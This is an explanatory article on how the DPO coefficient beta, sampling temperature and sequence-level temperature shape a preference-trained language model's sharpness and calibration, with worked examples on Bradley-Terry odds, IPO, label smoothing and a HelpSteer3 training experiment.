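# Temperature in Direct Preference Optimization: how it shapes the trained model, why overconfidence follows, and how it can be adjusted

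## Preference training, DPO and three meanings of temperature

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a person (or another model) preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure behind assistants such as ChatGPT. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), Lambert recalls that developers needed until about the fall of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then led to a large body of research on it. DPO is now one of several interchangeable optimizers that developers run over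 many rounds of feedback.

DPO researchers use the word "temperature" for at least three different numbers: a coefficient in the training loss, a divisor applied when the model picks its next word, and an exponent on the probability of a whole response. All three can make a model's output more concentrated or more varied, so they are easy to mix up, but they are not interchangeable.

### From scores to probabilities

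A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The sampling temperature T divides the scores before that happens:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

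Here zᵢ is the score of token i. Suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2 for "blue", 1 for "grey" and 0 for "green".

| Sampling temperature | blue | grey | green | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. A token that scores one point higher than another is e^(1/T) times as likely, which is 7.4 times at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and "temperature 0" is shorthand for always picking that token. As T grows, the three probabilities each approach one third. Changing T doesn't change the ranking of the tokens at a given step.

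The last column of the table gives the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −log p over the tokens, with each token weighted by its own probability p. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and with three tokens it cannot exceed log 3, about 1.10. (Logarithms here are natural ones.)

A response is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so training code uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

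A model's probabilities can also be read as its confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in answer B. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

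For example, a model gives five answers, which are split into two groups by confidence. The first three have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, an average of 0.90, and two of them are right, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.67 = 0.23. The other two have confidences of 0.65 and 0.55, an average of 0.60, and one of them is right, so the gap is 0.10. The ECE is (3/5) × 0.23 + (2/5) × 0.10 = 0.18. Both groups are overconfident, but this can't be seen from the ECE alone because it has no sign. If both of the less confident answers had been right, the model would have been underconfident on them by 0.40, and the ECE would have risen to 0.30 even though the model got more answers right.

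Some survey questions have no agreed correct answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other policies. A model that puts 99% probability on a higher minimum wage is overconfident in a different sense, because it overstates how many people hold the majority view. Both senses matter for DPO because its training data record what people prefer, while benchmarks mostly check what is correct.

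### Preference pairs, reward models and the KL penalty

*DPO Trainer*, the DPO documentation for Hugging Face's TRL training library, gives a minimal preference pair with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green". Real pairs are longer and less clear-cut. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two candidate replies and a label showing which one a human preferred.

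To learn from such labels, a developer needs an assumption about how they arise. RLHF and DPO usually borrow the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

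The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability. The formula can also convert a split of opinion into a reward difference. If 80% of people prefer the first response, its reward is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The rewards therefore encode both which response people prefer and how lopsided that preference is.

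RLHF puts these labels to use in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that outputs one number per response, by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the chosen response ("w" for winner) and y_l the rejected one. They then let the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy and write π(y|x) for the probability it gives to response y. The goal of the reinforcement learning stage is to maximize

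average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen model that represents the starting point of training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero only if the two distributions match. The coefficient β multiplies this divergence to give the penalty for moving away from the reference. If the T = 1 row of the table above were the reference and the T = 0.5 row the policy, the divergence would be about 0.12. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be 0.012, so the sharper distribution would score higher on the objective if it raised the average reward by more than 0.012.

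Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without a penalty the policy could move towards responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The penalty should also preserve variety by keeping the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The reference is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which it imitates good example responses. No such model was available for the dialogue data, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning a base model on the chosen responses alone.

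### The DPO loss

RLHF needs a separate reward model and a training loop in which the language model keeps generating text. DPO does away with both. It relies on a mathematical fact: the penalized objective has an exact optimum, in which the policy's probabilities determine the rewards up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. That constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which compares two responses to the same prompt. The policy can therefore take the place of the reward model, and the loss for one pair is

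L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected response. Their difference is the margin, Δ. Each log-ratio times β is that response's implicit reward, which stands in for a reward model's score. The logistic function converts the difference in implicit rewards into the probability of the observed label under the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is the negative log of that probability, so a higher probability gives a lower loss. Training minimizes the average loss over all pairs. Lambert shows that the whole computation takes four lines of code.

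Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −12 under the policy and −13 under the reference, and the rejected response has −15 and −14. The log-ratios are +1 and −1, so Δ = 2. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are +0.1 and −0.1, the logistic function gives σ(0.2) = 0.55, and the loss is 0.598. This is slightly lower than 0.693 (log 2), the loss for every pair at the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical and Δ = 0.

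With β = 0.5, the same log-probabilities give σ(1) = 0.73 and a loss of 0.313. With β = 0.1, the margin would have to rise from 2 to 10 to give the same loss. Because margins are logarithms, a margin of 2 means that the policy's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are 7.4 times the reference's odds, and a margin of 10 means that they are about 22,000 times as high. A small β therefore requires a much bigger change in the model to reach the same loss.

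The loss depends on the log-ratios only through their difference. If the chosen response had fallen to −14 and the rejected one to −17, the margin would still be 2 and the loss would not change, although both responses had become less likely. This happens in practice. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing rejected responses, not by making chosen ones more likely, and Lambert points to a training run on the small Olmo 1B model in which chosen responses could lose probability while the margin grew.

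### Three numbers with one name

The coefficient β is the temperature specific to preference training. An older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* called it "the temperature parameter for the DPO loss", typically between 0.1 and 0.5. The current edition describes it as controlling deviation from the reference model and sets it to 0.1 by default. Researchers still use the older name, as in *SP^2DPO* (2026), which calls β a "scalar temperature hyperparameter". Slocum and colleagues put the usual range lower, at 0.01 to 0.1.

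Calling β a temperature makes more sense for the optimal policy than for the loss. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(r/β), so β divides the reward just as T divides a score in the softmax, and a smaller β gives a sharper optimum. In the loss, β multiplies the margin, so a larger β makes the logistic curve steeper, which is the opposite of what a higher temperature does in the softmax.

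The sampling temperature T takes effect when the model generates text. Anyone who runs the model can change T between requests, but changing β requires a new training run.

The third quantity is a sequence-level temperature, s, which raises the probability of each complete response to the power 1/s and then rescales the results to add up to one. If a prompt had two possible responses, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, s = 2 would change them to 0.67 and 0.33. For a one-token response this is the same as sampling at T = 2, but for longer responses the two differ because T rescales at every token. Applying s during generation is hard because it requires a sum over all possible responses, so researchers build it into training. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights, α for the policy's entropy and β for its closeness to the reference, and their s is the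 ratio α/β. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, make the same split but define α relative to β, so their α is s. Both methods reduce to ordinary DPO when s = 1.

*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β and T one at a time, and they affected the DPO model's score differently. With responses generated at T = 0, the score fell from 72.26 to 64.85 and then 58.59 as β rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.8. With β at 0.1, the score was 72.26 at T = 0, 70.70 at T = 0.3 and 72.65 at T = 0.7, with no clear trend. This is only one set of comparisons, and other models or tasks may well be more sensitive to T.

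Standard DPO has no sampling temperature during training. The log-probabilities in its loss come from the plain softmax, which is equivalent to T = 1 for both the policy and the reference. Hugging Face lists dozens of settings for its DPO trainer, but none is a sampling temperature. By contrast, its trainer for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method, divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities (*grpo_trainer.py*). That method learns from responses the model has just generated at some T, so its log-probabilities should describe the distribution those responses came from. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no responses during training, so its training code has no such T to match.

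People often sample from the finished model at a temperature other than 1. Omura and colleagues observe that a sampling temperature below 1, such as 0.6, often gives better results in evaluations, but that nothing guarantees the sharpened distribution is optimal for DPO's training objective. DPO's theory describes the policy at T = 1, and how sharp that policy should be depends on β.

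## How β sets the sharpness of the optimal policy

The penalized objective from RLHF has an exact solution. For a prompt x, the best policy is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference probability π_ref(y|x) times exp(r(x, y) / β), divided by a normalizing constant Z(x), where r(x, y) is the response's reward. Z(x) is the sum of that product over every possible response, so the probabilities add up to one. RLHF and DPO share this optimum, so its sharpness matters for both.

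### Deriving the optimum

Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

with both sums running over all responses. Imagine moving a sliver of probability from response a to response b. Per unit of probability moved, the average reward changes by r(b) − r(a), and the penalty changes by β times the difference between log(π(b) / π_ref(b)) and log(π(a) / π_ref(a)). At the optimum no such move can raise J, so the two changes must be equal for every pair of responses. This means that the quantity

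r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

has the same value, c, for all responses. Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) × exp(−c/β). The probabilities must add up to one, so exp(c/β) has to equal Z, and the formula for π\* follows. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same result with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for optimizing under a constraint.

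Rafailov and colleagues take a different route, which also proves that this is the best policy and the only one. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so any other policy scores lower.

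Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 1, 2 and 0.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.4% | 32.7% | 17.9% |
| 1 | 36.0% | 58.7% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.008% | 99.992% | under 0.001% |

With a large β, the optimal policy stays close to the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy concentrates all its probability on the response with the highest reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generation, proves this limit by comparing each output's probability with that of the best output. The ratio contains the factor exp((r − r_best)/β), which goes to zero as β does for any output with a lower reward. The limit doesn't depend on the reference probabilities, as long as the reference gives the best output a nonzero probability.

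This exponential form is the Boltzmann, or Gibbs, distribution from physics, with β dividing reward as temperature divides energy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the form through reinforcement learning, where Ziebart derived it in 2010 for a uniform reference, and notes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it independently.

### How the normalizing constant cancels

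The formula for π\* is hard to use directly because nobody can compute Z. The OPT-1.3B language model has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, according to Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, so there are about 10^47 possible responses of just ten tokens. DPO gets around this by solving for the reward instead of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

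The term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt. In the difference between the rewards of two responses it therefore disappears:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β × [ log(π\*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π\*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) ]

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference. Applying the logistic function to the right-hand side gives the probability that a rater prefers y₁, written entirely in terms of two language models. The DPO loss is the negative log of the probability of each observed label, with π\* replaced by the policy in training.

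Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written as β times the log-ratio of a policy to the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so writing rewards this way loses no generality.

### The 1/β power law

Suppose that a share p of raters prefers y₁ to y₂, and that the learned rewards reproduce this share exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward difference is then log(p / (1 − p)). Dividing the formula for π\*(y₁) by the one for π\*(y₂) removes Z again:

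π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

Inserting the reward difference gives

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

This is the two-response result of Slocum and colleagues, written as odds. The optimal policy's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, multiplied by the reference odds.

If 80% of raters prefer y₁, their odds are 4 to 1. Let the reference give both responses the same probability. With β = 1 the policy's odds are also 4 to 1, and it chooses y₁ 80% of the time. With β = 0.5 the odds are 4², or 16 to 1, which is 94%. With β = 0.1 they are 4^10, or about a million to one, which is 99.9999%. Smaller majorities grow too:

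| Raters preferring y₁ | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. At β = 0.1, any majority above about 61% gets more than 99% of the probability. At β = 0.01, the bottom of the range Slocum and colleagues consider typical, even a 51–49 split becomes 98–2.

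Xiao and colleagues stress that this distortion remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, preference collapse. The calculation assumes that training can learn p, but most datasets have only one label per pair, and a single label doesn't show how other raters would have voted.

The law extends to more than two responses if the raters' preferences follow the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry to rankings. Slocum and colleagues show that p is then the share of people who like a given response best. In their hypothetical survey on income inequality, 55% of people prefer the most popular answer. If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, the optimal policy would choose that answer 81% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.996% of the time at β = 0.1. Some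 patterns of preference don't fit the Plackett-Luce model, such as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### One coefficient, two jobs

Taking logarithms turns the power law into a sum:

policy log-odds = reference log-odds + (1/β) × rater log-odds

As Slocum and colleagues point out, β therefore controls both how much the reference counts relative to the raters and how sharp the resulting distribution is. Both effects come from the KL penalty, which combines an entropy term with a reference term. A developer who lowers β to give the raters more weight relative to the reference also gets a sharper policy, unless the two terms have separate weights.

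This makes it hard to reproduce the raters' proportions. Suppose the reference favors y₂ by 10 to 1, while 80% of raters prefer y₁. The optimal policy chooses y₁ 29% of the time at β = 1, 62% at β = 0.5 and 99.999% at β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues state that matching the raters' proportions requires β = 1 and a uniform reference, though another β can match them for a particular pair by chance. If the reference favors y₂ by 4 to 1, for instance, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 chooses y₁ 80% of the time when 80% of raters prefer it, but only 36% of the time when 60% do.

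Real reference models are far from uniform. Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and computed how the reference model divided its probability between them. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the share of one response was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect length is part of the cause, since longer responses are usually less likely.

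Suppose that one response has 20 more tokens than another, each with probability 0.5, and that the two are otherwise equally likely. Under the reference model, the odds against the longer response are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. If 80% of raters prefer the longer response, their odds of 4 to 1 in its favor reduce the odds against it to about 262,000 to 1 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds become 4^10 = 2^20 to 1, and the policy is split evenly between the two responses. For long responses, β = 1 can therefore preserve differences in the reference model that have little to do with quality, while a small β gives the raters' judgment more weight against those differences.

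Removing the reference altogether creates another problem, because most strings of tokens are meaningless and the reference keeps the policy away from them. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with an entropy term in place of the KL penalty, it often failed to produce natural text. Its perplexity, which is generally lower for more natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF.

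### Why both a larger and a smaller β can "sharpen"

β also has a statistical interpretation, which Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives from a model of how raters make mistakes. Each rater perceives a response's reward plus some random error. For a suitable distribution of errors, the probability of preferring y₁ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / s_a)

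where s_a is the scale of the noise (it has nothing to do with the sequence-level temperature s). If y₁ has a reward 1 higher than y₂, raters choose it 99.995% of the time when s_a = 0.1, 73% when s_a = 1 and 52% when s_a = 10. Now write λ for the weight of the KL penalty. At the optimum the reward difference equals λ times the margin Δ, so the probability becomes σ(λΔ / s_a). Comparing this with the σ(βΔ) in the DPO loss gives

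β = λ / s_a

In DPO, β is the weight of the KL penalty divided by s_a, the noise scale of the raters. The usual presentation sets s_a to 1, so β equals that weight.

Kruzhilov points out that the DPO likelihood depends only on the ratio β = λ/s_a, so preference labels can't identify λ and s_a separately. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and raters prefer y₁ 80% of the time. If s_a = 1 and λ = 0.1, the reward difference is 1.39, and the weak penalty lets the policy respond strongly to it. If s_a = 10 and λ = 1, the raters are ten times as noisy, so the same split implies a reward difference of 13.9, but the penalty is also ten times as strong. The loss and the optimal policy are the same in both cases, and the policy chooses y₁ 99.9999% of the time. The same β can therefore amplify a modest preference or correct for unreliable raters.

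The ratio also helps explain why papers describing different curves disagree about the direction in which β works. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *SP²DPO* that larger values of β sharpen the decision boundary, while the analysis by Slocum and colleagues implies that smaller values give a more peaked policy.

He and Zhou's team describe the preference curve, σ(βΔ), which gives the predicted probability of a label and gets steeper as β rises. Less noisy raters also make the curve steeper, since a smaller s_a means a larger β.

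Slocum and colleagues describe the policy that fits the labels. Predicting an 80% preference requires a margin of log(4)/β, which is 1.4 at β = 1, 2.8 at β = 0.5 and 13.9 at β = 0.1. Lowering β flattens the preference curve, so a larger margin is needed to reach the same prediction, and this larger margin makes the optimal policy sharper.

He and colleagues also write that a smaller β anchors the policy more tightly to the reference. At the optimum, a smaller β instead lets the policy move further from the reference. Their claim can still be true of an actual training run, because β also scales the size of each update.

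### Is sharpening a fault?

If one response is better but raters sometimes choose the other by mistake, a policy that matches their proportions also reproduces their mistakes. When five independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority will be right 94% of the time. For the same 80% preference rate, and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, β = 0.5 also makes the optimal policy choose the better response 94% of the time. Slocum and colleagues, who otherwise argue against sharpening, accept that a lower temperature can remove noise much as a majority vote does. They note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset they train on, and that much of this disagreement may be random error.

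Sharpening can make sense even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose that 80% of users prefer one style of answer and 20% prefer another, and the prompt doesn't show which kind of user wrote it. Always using the majority style gives 80% of users what they want, while matching the proportions does so for only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The drawback of always using the majority style is that the same 20% of users are disappointed every time.

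Rafailov and colleagues note that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. This is a good reason not to copy popular opinion on factual questions, but a weaker argument for a small β, which amplifies whatever most raters prefer. If 60% of raters share the misconception and label accordingly, and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, β = 0.1 leads the trained model to assert the misconception 98% of the time. Careful raters would help, but a small β would help only once most raters were right.

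*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement between raters into noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or errors, and signal, which comes from tasks where raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Better procedures can reduce the noise, but the paper argues that researchers should record and analyze the signal. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in human-labeled preference datasets into ten categories. Most disagreements came from factors such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style, which they take as evidence against the common assumption that disagreement is simply noise. If a prompt has two reasonable interpretations, raters who disagree can both be right, and a majority vote then discards a valid answer.

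Some uses of a model depend on the proportion of people who prefer each option. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The choice might depend on whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80, so a model that turns every majority into near-unanimity would be a poor basis for the decision.

Variety can also help a model solve problems. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. A policy that kept these proportions would have a 99% chance of trying coordinates at least once in ten attempts. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that favors neither method, the chance falls to 16%. The sharper policy would be better for a single attempt at a problem where the popular method usually works.

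Another reason to move β away from 1, given by Xiao and colleagues, is that the learned rewards may be wrong. A reward model that overfits its comparisons can exaggerate the differences between responses, and dividing the rewards by β can correct their scale. If raters split 80–20 but the reward model predicts 94–6, β = 2 restores the 80–20 split when the reference model gives both responses equal probability. The usual values of 0.1 or less would exaggerate the preference further. A β below 1 would be right if the rewards understated the differences, for instance because random labeling errors had pulled the observed splits towards 50–50.

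A policy can also fall between proportional representation and majority rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) infers from pairwise comparisons which mixes of rater groups could have produced them, and aligns the policy in proportion to those groups. It adds an adjustable softmax that moves the policy towards the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. A developer could then choose how far to follow the majority without changing the weight on the reference policy.

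Standard DPO uses the same β for every pair in the dataset. If a β of 0.1 turns a 60–40 split between two answers to a sum into a nearly certain correct answer, it also turns a 60–40 split between two tones for a poem into a nearly certain choice of one tone.

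## Why training overshoots or falls short of the optimum

If 80% of raters prefer one response to another, the optimal policy has a margin of log(4)/β, or 13.9 at β = 0.1. DPO training could reach this margin if the dataset contained the same pair many times, with four out of five labels favoring the first response. Most datasets contain each pair once, with one label, so the observed preference is 100%. The DPO loss for such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. The final margin therefore depends on training details such as the learning rate and the number of steps.

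### What a single label does to the loss

When a share p of the labels for a pair favors y₁, the average loss is

L = −p log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βΔ)

where Δ is the margin in favor of y₁. As Δ grows, the labels for y₁ pull the loss down and the labels for y₂ push it up. The two effects balance at Δ = log(p / (1 − p)) / β. At β = 0.1 this is 46 for p = 99% and 69 for 99.9%.

At p = 100%, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum, whatever the value of β. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.0067 at a margin of 50 and 0.00005 at 100. With β = 1, it reaches the same values at margins of 5 and 10.

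Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) object to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward than the one it beats. The optimal policy then gives the loser a probability of zero, however large the KL penalty coefficient. Small samples can cause the same problem even when opinion is divided, because the sampled raters may all agree. If 80% of people prefer y₁, three independent raters will be unanimous 52% of the time, and a single rater always produces a unanimous result.

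RLHF learns from the same labels, but Azar and colleagues note that developers regularize its reward model, which keeps the learned rewards finite even when the labels are unanimous. The KL penalty can then still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO loses this source of some protection because it has no separate reward model, a point that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats.

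Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a toy problem with no prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contained each pair once, with A beating both B and C, and B beating C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on always choosing A at every value of the coefficient they tried. In another test, a response that had never won a comparison ended up with zero probability, again at every value. They expect this to be more common in real data, because a small dataset drawn from a huge space of responses will include many responses that appear once and lose.

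Unlike in this toy problem, a language model's responses all share the same weights. If 80% of raters prefer short answers, a dataset may contain thousands of similar pairs with conflicting labels, and the model can learn roughly the 80–20 split from them. But a network large enough to memorize its training pairs can also fit every label separately, and doing so lowers the loss.

### Losses with a finite target margin

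One remedy is label smoothing, which treats every label as wrong with some small probability ε. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed a version for DPO in a 2023 technical note. In the form that Kruzhilov gives, the loss is

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ)

This is the loss for a divided pair with p = 1 − ε, so its minimum is at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε)/β. With ε = 10% and β = 0.1, this target margin is log(9)/0.1, or about 22.

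Azar and colleagues instead changed what the policy maximizes. They wrote RLHF and DPO as special cases of one objective, which rewards a policy for Ψ(p), minus the usual KL penalty, where p is the probability that a rater prefers its response to an alternative. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. Raising p from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to Ψ, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31.

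Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), uses Ψ(p) = p, so the same two improvements are worth 0.1 and 0.009. For a pair with one label, the resulting loss is, up to a constant factor,

L = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

The loss is lowest at Δ = 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. Going past the target raises the loss again.

| Loss, for a pair with one label | Target margin at β = 0.1 | Target margin at β = 0.5 | Change in odds at β = 0.1 |
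|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | none | unlimited |
| DPO with 10% label smoothing | 22 | 4.4 | 3.5 billion times |
| IPO | 5 | 1 | 148 times |

The last column shows how many times higher the policy's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are than the reference's. Label smoothing at β = 0.1 stops the margin from growing forever, but the finite target is still extreme. A model that reached it would almost never write the rejected response unless the reference had overwhelmingly favored that response.

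With IPO, β controls the outcome even when preferences are unanimous. If the reference model gives each of two responses a 50% probability and everybody prefers the first, IPO's optimal policy chooses the first 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO's optimal policy chooses it 100% of the time at all three values.

IPO's drawback is that it gives every pair with one label the same target, an implicit reward difference of 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a 62–38 split among raters, which is too wide for a near-tie and too narrow when one response is correct and the other is nonsense. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that using the same target amplifies the training signal on pairs where the responses are nearly equal in quality and dampens it on pairs where one is much better.

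A fixed target may also be too small to change which response the model prefers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) observes that IPO's target adds 1/(2β) to the reference model's log-odds for the chosen response over the rejected one. If the reference model favors the rejected response by more than that, the trained model will still favor it at zero IPO loss. At β = 0.1, this happens when the reference model's odds against the chosen response exceed 148 to 1. Eight extra tokens in the chosen response, each with probability 0.5, are enough to produce odds of 256 to 1, so IPO can leave many longer responses ranked below shorter ones that raters liked less.

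### What stops a DPO run

Since the DPO loss has no minimum for a pair with one label, something else must end the growth of the margin. An optimizer changes the model's weights in small steps, whose size depends on the learning rate and on the gradient, the slope of the loss. For one pair, the slope with respect to the margin has size

β × σ(−βΔ)

Kruzhilov points out that β determines how quickly the slope shrinks as the margin Δ grows, because it appears inside the logistic function, and also multiplies the whole slope, much as a learning rate would, because it appears in front of the function. At the start of training, when Δ = 0, the slope is β/2, which is 0.05 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0005 at β = 0.001. A small β therefore puts the optimum far from the starting model and also slows the model's progress towards it.

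To estimate where training ends, Kruzhilov assumes that updates stop mattering once the slope falls below a threshold, written here as g. This single number stands in for random noise in the updates, the gradual lowering of the learning rate, and the limited length of training. Setting β × σ(−βΔ) equal to g gives

β / (1 + exp(βΔ)) = g

and solving for the margin gives

Δ = (1/β) × log(β/g − 1)

If β is 2g or less, the slope is already at or below the threshold when training begins, so the model learns nothing. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β increases above 2g, the stopping margin rises to a peak and then falls. Setting the margin's derivative with respect to β to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, where v = β/g − 1. The solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6g, where the margin is about 0.28/g. For much larger β, the margin shrinks roughly as log(β/g)/β.

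In this model the threshold is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the learning rate doubles g and the values of β at which the dead zone and the peak occur. The threshold also depends on the network and the data.

### The HelpSteer3 experiment

Kruzhilov tested these predictions by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Removing ties left 36,299 pairs for training and 1,920 for validation. The runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model frozen. The optimizer was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes each update proportional to the gradient. The learning rate schedule and the batch size of 24 were the same for every β, and each run passed through the data six times.

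The main comparison covered four values of β, with five random seeds each. At the first recorded step, gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%, as the formula requires. By the end of training, the KL divergence from the reference was 0.04 per token at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. At a divergence of 0.83, a typical token written by the trained model is about 2.3 times as likely under that model as under the reference. At 0.54, it is about 1.7 times as likely. The divergence rose with β across the three lowest values, whereas it should have fallen steadily if β acted only as the weight of the KL penalty.

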